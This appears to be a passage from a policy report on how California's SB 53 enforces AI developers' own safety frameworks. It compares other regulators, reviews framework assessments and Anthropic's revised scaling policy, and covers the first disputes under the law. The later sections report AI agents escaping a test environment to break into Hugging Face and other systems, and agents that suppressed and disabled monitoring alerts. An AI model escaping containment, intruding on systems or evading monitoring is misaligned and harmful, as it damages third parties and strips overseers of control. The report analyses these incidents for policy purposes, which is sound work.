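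This case closely resembles that of an AI developer that promises an outside review before every release but gets the review afterward. The SEC needed access to internal records because investors could see which shares the funds held but not when the questionnaires were filled in. It did not have to show that the late questionnaires had led to bad investments.

The SEC often cites this rule, but many of those cases also involve fraud or hidden fees, which the SEC could have punished without mentioning the adviser's policies. A count of the cases would therefore overstate how much the SEC depends on the rule.

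### Food safety plans

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires most American food factories to write and implement a food safety plan. Each company identifies the hazards in its own production, such as bacteria or undeclared allergens. It chooses its own controls, but they must significantly minimise or prevent the hazards that need controlling. The company must then monitor the controls, correct failures and keep records.

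Companies do not submit these plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. FDA inspectors read them at the factory, compare them with the company's records and can reject the plans themselves. For example, an inspector can object if a maker of ready-to-eat salads leaves listeria out of its analysis.

Congress told the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic factories at least every three years and other domestic factories at least every five. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in January 2025 that the FDA had missed its inspection targets since 2018.

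The FDA usually begins enforcement with written observations after an inspection, and may then send a public warning letter. It can also ask a court to stop production. If a factory's food is likely to cause serious harm, the FDA can suspend the factory's registration, which prevents it from selling food. Warning letters often cite faults in the plan alongside dirty equipment or contaminated products, so counting the letters does not show exactly how many companies broke their own plans.

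### Platforms' terms of service in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 sets a substantive minimum for some duties but not others. Platforms must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, explain in their terms of service how they protect users from it, and apply those terms consistently. Similar rules protect children on services they are likely to use. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes describing adequate safeguards.

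The largest platforms mostly choose their own rules for content that is lawful for adults. The government had planned to make them address certain kinds of harmful but legal content, but in late 2022 it replaced that plan with a duty to enforce whatever rules they wrote. If a platform states that it removes a kind of post, it must have proportionate systems designed to remove such posts. With some exceptions, it may not remove posts or ban users on grounds that are not in its terms. Because the duty concerns systems, a single overlooked post is not necessarily a breach.

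Ofcom can demand information, inspect a company's systems and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In late 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks, but none of its early fines was for a platform breaking its own terms. The duties on lawful content apply only to platforms on an official register, which Ofcom had not published by the end of 2025. It is therefore too early to tell from Britain whether a regulator with strong powers would enforce a platform's voluntary promises.

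### Which features go with enforcement

| | Substantive minimum | Review of the policy | Inspection power | Dedicated regulator | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalOPPA | None | None | No routine inspections | None | Two known charges for broken policies |
| Airline plans | On most subjects | Annual self-audit, which the regulator can request | Yes | Department of Transportation | At least nine orders, mostly over conduct that other rules also forbade |
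| Adviser policies | Must be reasonably designed to prevent violations | Annual self-review, and SEC examinations | Yes, routine | SEC | Frequent, including a case about late questionnaires |
| Food safety plans | Must control hazards | During inspections | Yes, routine | FDA | Warning letters, injunctions and suspensions |
| UK terms of service | For illegal content and children | Ofcom can request risk assessments | Yes | Ofcom | Early fines concerned other duties |

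In the sectors with active enforcement, a specialised regulator can inspect records, and minimum standards cover most of what companies must write. These regulators generally do not approve policies in advance, so active enforcement does not seem to require approval. SB 53 provides for neither an inspecting regulator nor minimum standards, and New York's new office cannot fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

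Minimum standards may also change which breaches a regulator pursues. The airline orders mostly enforced requirements that applied to every airline. The Goldman case is the clearest example here of a penalty for breaking a procedure the company had chosen. An inspector with a minimum standard to enforce can do a lot of useful work without ever testing whether companies keep their more ambitious promises.

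Comparing four sectors cannot establish that any of these features causes enforcement. The features tend to occur together, and legislatures may give inspectors to industries whose failures have already alarmed the public. Victims also differ, since a stranded passenger is more likely to complain than a customer with an old address on file. But the subject of privacy probably isn't the main reason CalOPPA has led to so few enforcement cases. Once California had a newer privacy law with substantive rules and an agency to help enforce it, officials brought 12 cases in little more than a year.

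## Assessments of AI developers' frameworks

SB 53's compliance duty is only as demanding as the framework a developer writes. Outside groups have graded and compared developers' safety policies, but mostly those adopted voluntarily before the law took effect. Anthropic has since published a separate document to comply with the law.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, an organisation that wants AI companies to manage risk as formally as other dangerous industries do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies that had published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and others to adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation. A framework therefore scores well if it resembles a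 safety plan from one of those industries.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what it does to reduce risk, and who oversees these decisions. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A framework scores 0 per cent if it never mentions the subject, 25 per cent for a partial answer with few details, 75 per cent for a thorough one with minor gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored oversight, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

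Vague wording lowers a framework's score, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". A promise to have an outside laboratory review every model before release would score higher than one to involve outside experts "where appropriate". The scores are therefore a rough guide to how much of a framework a state could enforce. They are a poorer guide to safety, because a company can get points for a clear threshold that is far too high.

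Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, though that includes small companies that SB 53 probably does not cover. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The scores are low partly because the frameworks were measured against practice in nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods.

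The results on wording matter more for SB 53. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vagueness makes it difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept", as a court would have to do under SB 53. The companies wrote these frameworks before the act took effect, so its penalties could have caused the vagueness only if a company anticipated them.

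The study graded companies' written frameworks and not their conduct. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent.

### Letter grades and common elements

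The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on its reviewers' judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The reviewers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode. The grades were based on public documents and companies' answers to an optional questionnaire.

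| Company | SaferAI score for framework, 2025 | Institute's grade for frameworks, July 2026 | Institute's overall grade, December 2025 | Institute's overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | D | F |

The two assessments rank the same frameworks best and worst among these companies, but differ on Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because it described specific threat scenarios and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". A score based on wording is more useful for judging what SB 53 can enforce.

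The two editions of the index allow a rough comparison of companies before and after the law. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the earlier edition a month before SB 53 took effect. By July, OpenAI and xAI had lower overall grades and Meta had a slightly higher one. These changes give no sign that the law improved companies' conduct, but the overall grades also cover subjects that SB 53 does not regulate, such as current harms, and reviewers may have become stricter.

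The evaluation group METR compares frameworks without scoring them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated on 9 December 2025 according to METR's list of publications. The paper identifies components that the policies share, such as plans for internal and external oversight and for updating the policy. It also describes differences. Nvidia and Cohere, for example, emphasise the risks of particular uses instead of concentrating on catastrophes. A list of common elements can show that companies address a subject, but not how firmly they commit themselves. SB 53's content list has the same weakness.

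METR has a stake in the idea of such policies because it helped develop and promote them in 2023. It offers companies a free template, which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice, according to METR (2025). It accepts no payment for assessing risks, but according to its *Featured Research* page, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them.

### Anthropic's two documents

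Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, rather than using the Responsible Scaling Policy it had published since 2023. Anthropic announced that the older document would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

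SB 53 did not create a public register of frameworks, so finding out which developers had complied by January 2026 requires searching each company's website. Readers cannot infer compliance from the voluntary frameworks that SaferAI graded, because a company can designate a different document under the act, as Anthropic did.

Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic endorsed it as a way to formalise existing practices, such as its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now has a separate, newer document that California can enforce most easily, but its best-known promises are in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it "more comprehensive", so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent describes a policy that the company treats as voluntary.

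The split also has an innocent explanation, which is that the documents define catastrophe differently. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A footnote leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". If a model carried out a cyberattack that killed 60 people, the attack could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would probably be too small to count as one under the voluntary policy.

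Anthropic's binding compliance framework also covers some risks that its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy now leaves out. The company's summary of the framework lists cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which are all missing from the February 2026 version of the policy. The voluntary policy contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research and conditions under which Anthropic would delay a model, neither of which appears in the summary. Anthropic has therefore chosen which promises California can most easily enforce, but it has not simply picked the weaker ones.

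The attorney general might try to enforce both documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits SB 53's definition of a framework, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could reply that the act requires only one framework, which it has published. Even if a court agreed, the act's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still cover the voluntary policy.

Anthropic's experience shows why a company might not want a detailed policy to be legally binding. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, according to its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's framework under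 SB 53, which has no fault standard for such breaches, the company could have been penalized for the three-day delay.

### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to wait if a model became dangerously capable before the safeguards were ready.

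Version 3.0 requires a delay in only two situations, and both concern models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

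Suppose Anthropic and one competitor both develop such a model, and the competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so neither condition applies. The policy then allows Anthropic to proceed even if its own safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it described the goals as "not hard commitments". An outside organisation will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review resembles the audit Illinois will require from 2028, except that Anthropic can cancel the review by revising the policy.

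Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. No single company could implement some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

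Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the original design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that rigid commitments could divert staff from more useful safety work and encourage them to meet the letter of a rule instead of its purpose. The old policy also distorted how the company assessed its own models. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article critical of the change, quotes him on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this disincentive to look for risks.

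A decision from the same month illustrates this pressure. The old policy required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risk of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

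### The critics' reply

Critics argue that the old pledge was valuable because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government action. Anthropic would probably attract less scrutiny if it disclosed a high risk in a Risk Report and defended the release there. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without copying its new reports. Anthropic will still set most of its own goals and judge whether it has met them.

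Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, nevertheless came to view the change more favourably after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the pledge had never been absolute. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next version widened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They therefore preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Karnofsky conceded that many people had understood the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

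Anthropic argues that it cannot act alone, which implies that governments should make everyone act together. In March, Williams and Freund thought the company was doing too little to bring this about. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law under which developers would answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their safety tests. This partly meets the objection, though a company gives up much less by proposing a law than by pausing.

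### Later revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some of the changes made it stricter. In April the company said it would "strongly consider" pausing even when the policy did not require it, though this did not oblige it to do so. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

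Other changes probably loosened it. In February, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" to make them. Since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work requires. A model that made an expert team much faster, but could not replace the experts, might meet the first threshold but not the second. Anthropic said it changed the wording to better match the danger it had in mind.

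In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. It wanted to limit access to very sensitive information as the company grew, but fewer employees can now check whether the public version omits something important. These revisions all took effect before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later that month, so they were not a response to the attack.

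The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose scores on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues.

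### Liability, competition or new knowledge

A company could weaken a policy because of legal liability, competition or new knowledge. Some of these explanations are more likely than others, given the dates and the companies' own accounts.

| Change | Most likely explanation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles the interval between tests (October 2024) | New knowledge, since rushed tests had been less useful | The company had just missed a deadline |
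| xAI removes thresholds (August 2025) | Unclear, though SB 53 was not yet law | Its new model had already exceeded them |
| Anthropic writes a separate framework for SB 53 (December 2025) | Legal liability | The act covers risks that the older policy does not |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Competition | The company also cites design flaws and inconclusive tests |
| Anthropic rewrites its biological threshold (May 2026) | Unclear | Better knowledge and a wish to avoid costly safeguards could produce the same text |

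Liability is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. The company had already moved its obligations under SB 53 into another document, and Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, starting well before Newsom signed the act. Anthropic's lawyers may have feared that a court would treat the voluntary policy as binding too, but neither the company nor Karnofsky gave that as a reason.

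Competition is the better explanation, because the remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic had only learned that its thresholds were badly designed, it could have written better ones and still promised to pause at them. But this explanation comes largely from Anthropic itself, and a company would rather blame a broken promise on its competitors than on its own commercial interests.

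The weaker commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to explain. Competition might have pushed all three to weaken them, but large developers also began to face possible penalties under SB 53 at about the same time. Comparing each company's binding and voluntary documents would help distinguish the two causes. Competition should weaken both kinds of document, so if a company weakened only its binding promises, fear of penalties would be the more likely cause.

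SB 53 may make future changes easier to interpret. Stelling and colleagues complained that companies had weakened commitments without publishing clear reasons, and the act now requires a developer to justify any material change to its framework. In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly". Two months later, it explained at length why it had changed its own pledge to pause. The company maintains that its Responsible Scaling Policy is outside the act, and if that is correct, the explanation was voluntary.

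## The first disputes under SB 53

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and the group claimed that the company had left out safeguards the framework required for such a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

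### A rule with a disputed condition

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under its Preparedness Framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity, which means that OpenAI considered it capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking. According to Nolan, the framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

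OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nolan traces the phrase "in conjunction with" to the safety report published alongside the model, in which OpenAI had tried to clarify the framework.

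| Reading of the framework | High cyber risk, with long-range autonomy | High cyber risk, without long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI | Safeguards required | No safeguards required |

The Midas Project could therefore be right if the framework contained no condition about autonomy, or if it contained one that GPT-5.3-Codex met. The group pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. If those experts were honestly mistaken, OpenAI might still have broken its framework, because SB 53 has no fault standard for such breaches. OpenAI's best answer would be that the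 framework only required it to make a judgement, which it did.

A company might reasonably reserve costly safeguards for models that can pursue a plan for a long time, because other models have fewer opportunities to act against their developer. OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, but that doesn't show that OpenAI had published such a rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

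Internal documents from before the release would probably help more than further argument about the wording. If OpenAI's staff had assumed for months that the safeguards depended on autonomy, the clarification looks honest. If they first raised autonomy when they found that the safeguards weren't ready, it looks like an excuse.

### Who interprets a company's own rule

SB 53 does not assign any official to interpret frameworks. The developer interprets its own framework when it decides whether to release a model. If the attorney general disagrees with that interpretation, he can sue for a penalty, and a judge must decide what the framework means. The Midas Project cannot bring that case itself.

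The act doesn't tell the judge how to resolve an ambiguity, and rules from other areas of law favor different sides. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would help the Midas Project. Courts are also reluctant to punish people who had no fair warning of what a rule required. That would help OpenAI, though the argument is weak for a company that wrote the rule itself. OpenAI might also compare itself to a federal agency, since courts sometimes accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own unclear regulation. But they refuse to do so when the agency seems to have adopted the reading to win the case.

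SB 53 would work best if courts read ambiguities in a framework against the developer that wrote it, because a developer that wins every unclear case has a reason to write unclear rules. Developers could respond, however, by making their frameworks clearly weak, with phrases such as "where we judge it appropriate", which would leave a judge no ambiguity to resolve.

OpenAI's clarification might also count as a change to its framework. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but not when it only explains the existing text. As a fallback, OpenAI could argue that it had validly changed the rule by the time it released the model, but this would come close to admitting that the old rule had required the safeguards.

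A representative of the attorney general told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by late November 2026. The attorney general may have accepted OpenAI's reading, considered the matter too small, or still be investigating.

The possible penalty for OpenAI is probably lower than suggested by early reports, such as Nolan's, which said it could reach millions of dollars. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and releasing one model without one set of safeguards most naturally counts as one violation. For the total to exceed $1 million, the court would have to count each safeguard, or each day, as a separate violation.

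This dispute is some evidence against the prediction that outsiders will seldom detect breaches. The Midas Project made a plausible accusation within days by comparing what OpenAI had published about its rules with what it had published about the model. But it could do so only because OpenAI had publicly rated the model "high". If a developer gives a dangerous model a lower rating, outsiders have much less to compare. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little, letting a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

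### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office later filed against OpenAI. The agents ran on experimental models and had escaped a research environment meant to contain them. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards.

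The attack looks like the kind of event that a frontier AI safety law should cover, but the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cites a Politico report that the attack also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. The reporting duty and the compliance duty need to be considered separately because they depend on different parts of the act.

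A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines in four ways:

| Reportable incident | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near the act's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
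| The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Based on the public facts, the state's conclusion is clearly right about the first three rows. The last row is harder to judge. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but a test of a model's hacking ability doesn't necessarily test whether the model will deceive its developer. An attack by hundreds of agents without human direction also arguably shows an increased risk of a catastrophic attack.

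The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI or went unnoticed. In the complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape for weeks. If the signs were visible, the agents may not have needed to deceive anyone. Evidence of careless monitoring would therefore weaken the case that OpenAI had to report the incident.

A later discovery may fit the definition better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those agents were apparently doing real work, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. One could still dispute whether they used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports under SB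 53 are largely confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing.

### Did OpenAI break its framework?

None of these definitions limits the compliance duty. A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its framework, even if nobody is hurt and it has no incident to report. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that "we test models with advanced hacking abilities only in environments isolated from the internet". If its agents reach the internet during a test, it has broken that promise. Because the duty has no fault standard, the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had designed the environment carefully and the agents had got around its safeguards.

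A framework must also cover risks from a company's internal use of models, but OpenAI might argue that testing an experimental model is not "use". It might also argue that a break-in without mass harm falls outside the framework because frameworks concern catastrophic risk. The second argument seems weak if the framework makes a specific promise about containment. Developers contain dangerous models to prevent catastrophes, and a developer can break a promise to contain a model long before a catastrophe happens.

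The state's view of the reporting threshold therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI violated the act. Settling that would require comparing the framework in force in July with what happened inside OpenAI, and no official appears to have published such a comparison. The text of the act doesn't support the claim that the attack fell outside SB 53 altogether.

### Proposals to extend the law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, explained the gap differently. According to Pho, he thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53.

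Wiener is probably right about reporting. If a model acted autonomously without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the incident within 72 hours, even if no one had been injured. His case on prevention is less clear. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky models exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation. OpenAI could have claimed that exemption, and the state would have had to argue that the company's testing was unreasonable.

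On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the act, according to Constantin. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal security.

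The proposed monitoring duty would apply regardless of what a company had written in its framework, so OpenAI was asking for a small substantive minimum, which SB 53 lacks. The definition would probably cover the Hugging Face attack without proof of injury. It would not cover an attack on the developer's own systems, although Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

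This was a marked change of position. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had urged California to avoid duplicating other governments' rules and said it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice. It had also lobbied against SB 53. An expert cited by Fortune (2026) thought the August request might partly reflect a wish to prevent catastrophe, but might also hinder competitors and preserve OpenAI's lead. After its own models had attacked another company, OpenAI also had an obvious reason to show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. These motives are a reason to look closely at what the proposal left out, though they don't make it a bad proposal.

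No amendment along these lines appears to have passed by late November. OpenAI made its request ten days before the Legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August, which left little time for a new bill. A federal AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported was still pending in Congress in mid-November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

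### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta began investigating the attack in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta alleges that they misled and endangered the public by developing powerful models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

He alleges that Hugging Face was one of several victims, along with code repositories, informational websites and foreign government databases that held health information. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts cases the company reported rather than 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

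Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the large AI developers had found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Similar incidents at other developers may bear on whether California is treating OpenAI fairly, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

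### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance, and IBTimes UK describes the same two claims. The state alleges in the UCL claim that OpenAI made misleading statements about its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens the public and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

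The state therefore does not seem to be seeking SB 53's own penalties. It could still be relying on the act indirectly, because a breach of SB 53 could count as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. The caption does not rule this out, since in the Glow case the state alleged a breach of CalOPPA without citing that act on the complaint's front page. However, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* says the UCL claim concerns "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices and does not mention SB 53. The Associated Press and IBTimes UK reports do not mention it either. This coverage makes a central role for SB 53 unlikely, but does not exclude a minor one.

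Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" seems to serve as evidence of deception, as it would in an ordinary deception claim, rather than as a charge under the compliance duty, though it is worded like one. He makes it immediately after alleging that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading, and the alleged violations help to show that those assurances were false.

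The word "internal" also matters because SB 53 binds a developer to its published framework, not to every staff manual or security procedure. An unpublished policy cannot mislead the public by itself, but it can be evidence that OpenAI knew what precautions it should have taken. In a deception claim, the state can use such documents even if they were not part of the framework.

### Why use older laws?

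The simplest explanation is that the older laws cover more of what happened. The state can use the UCL against misleading statements in blog posts and customer materials, and it can use nuisance law against a danger to the public even if OpenAI made no promise about it. Under the compliance duty, the state would have to tie each failure to a particular commitment in the framework. The attack took place more than six months after SB 53 took effect, so timing cannot explain the choice.

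The difficulty of proof may also have mattered. Under the compliance duty, the state would not have to prove carelessness, but it would have to show that OpenAI's internal conduct departed from the framework's text. Bonta complains that OpenAI has withheld many of the records that might show this. OpenAI could also call the relevant sentence ambiguous, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex. In a deception claim, the court would consider how ordinary readers were likely to understand the company's statements, so a technical reading of the framework would help OpenAI less.

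SB 53's ban on false statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The UCL has no such exception, so a prosecutor who wanted to challenge OpenAI's public assurances would have good reason to choose it over SB 53.

The remedies are probably the best explanation. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The UCL and nuisance law let him seek such an order. If the state did rely on SB 53 through the UCL, it could also ask the court to order OpenAI to follow its framework.

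SB 53, however, allows a larger penalty per violation, up to $1 million, compared with the $2,500 the state seeks from each defendant for each UCL violation. The totals depend on what the court counts as a violation. The figures below assume that both defendants are liable under the UCL, that one is liable under SB 53, and that each item in a row counts as a separate violation.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum under the UCL | Maximum under SB 53 |
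|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | 1 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 | $80 million |
| Each agent in the attack, as IBTimes UK reports the number | About 700 | $3.5 million | $700 million |

If the court counted a separate violation for each customer whom OpenAI misled, the maximum penalty under the UCL would be $5 billion with a million customers. But the state could have claimed under both the UCL and SB 53, because SB 53 preserves other remedies and the UCL's penalties are cumulative. If it left SB 53 out entirely, it most likely had not found a clear breach of the framework or did not want a dispute over the framework's meaning to complicate a broader case.

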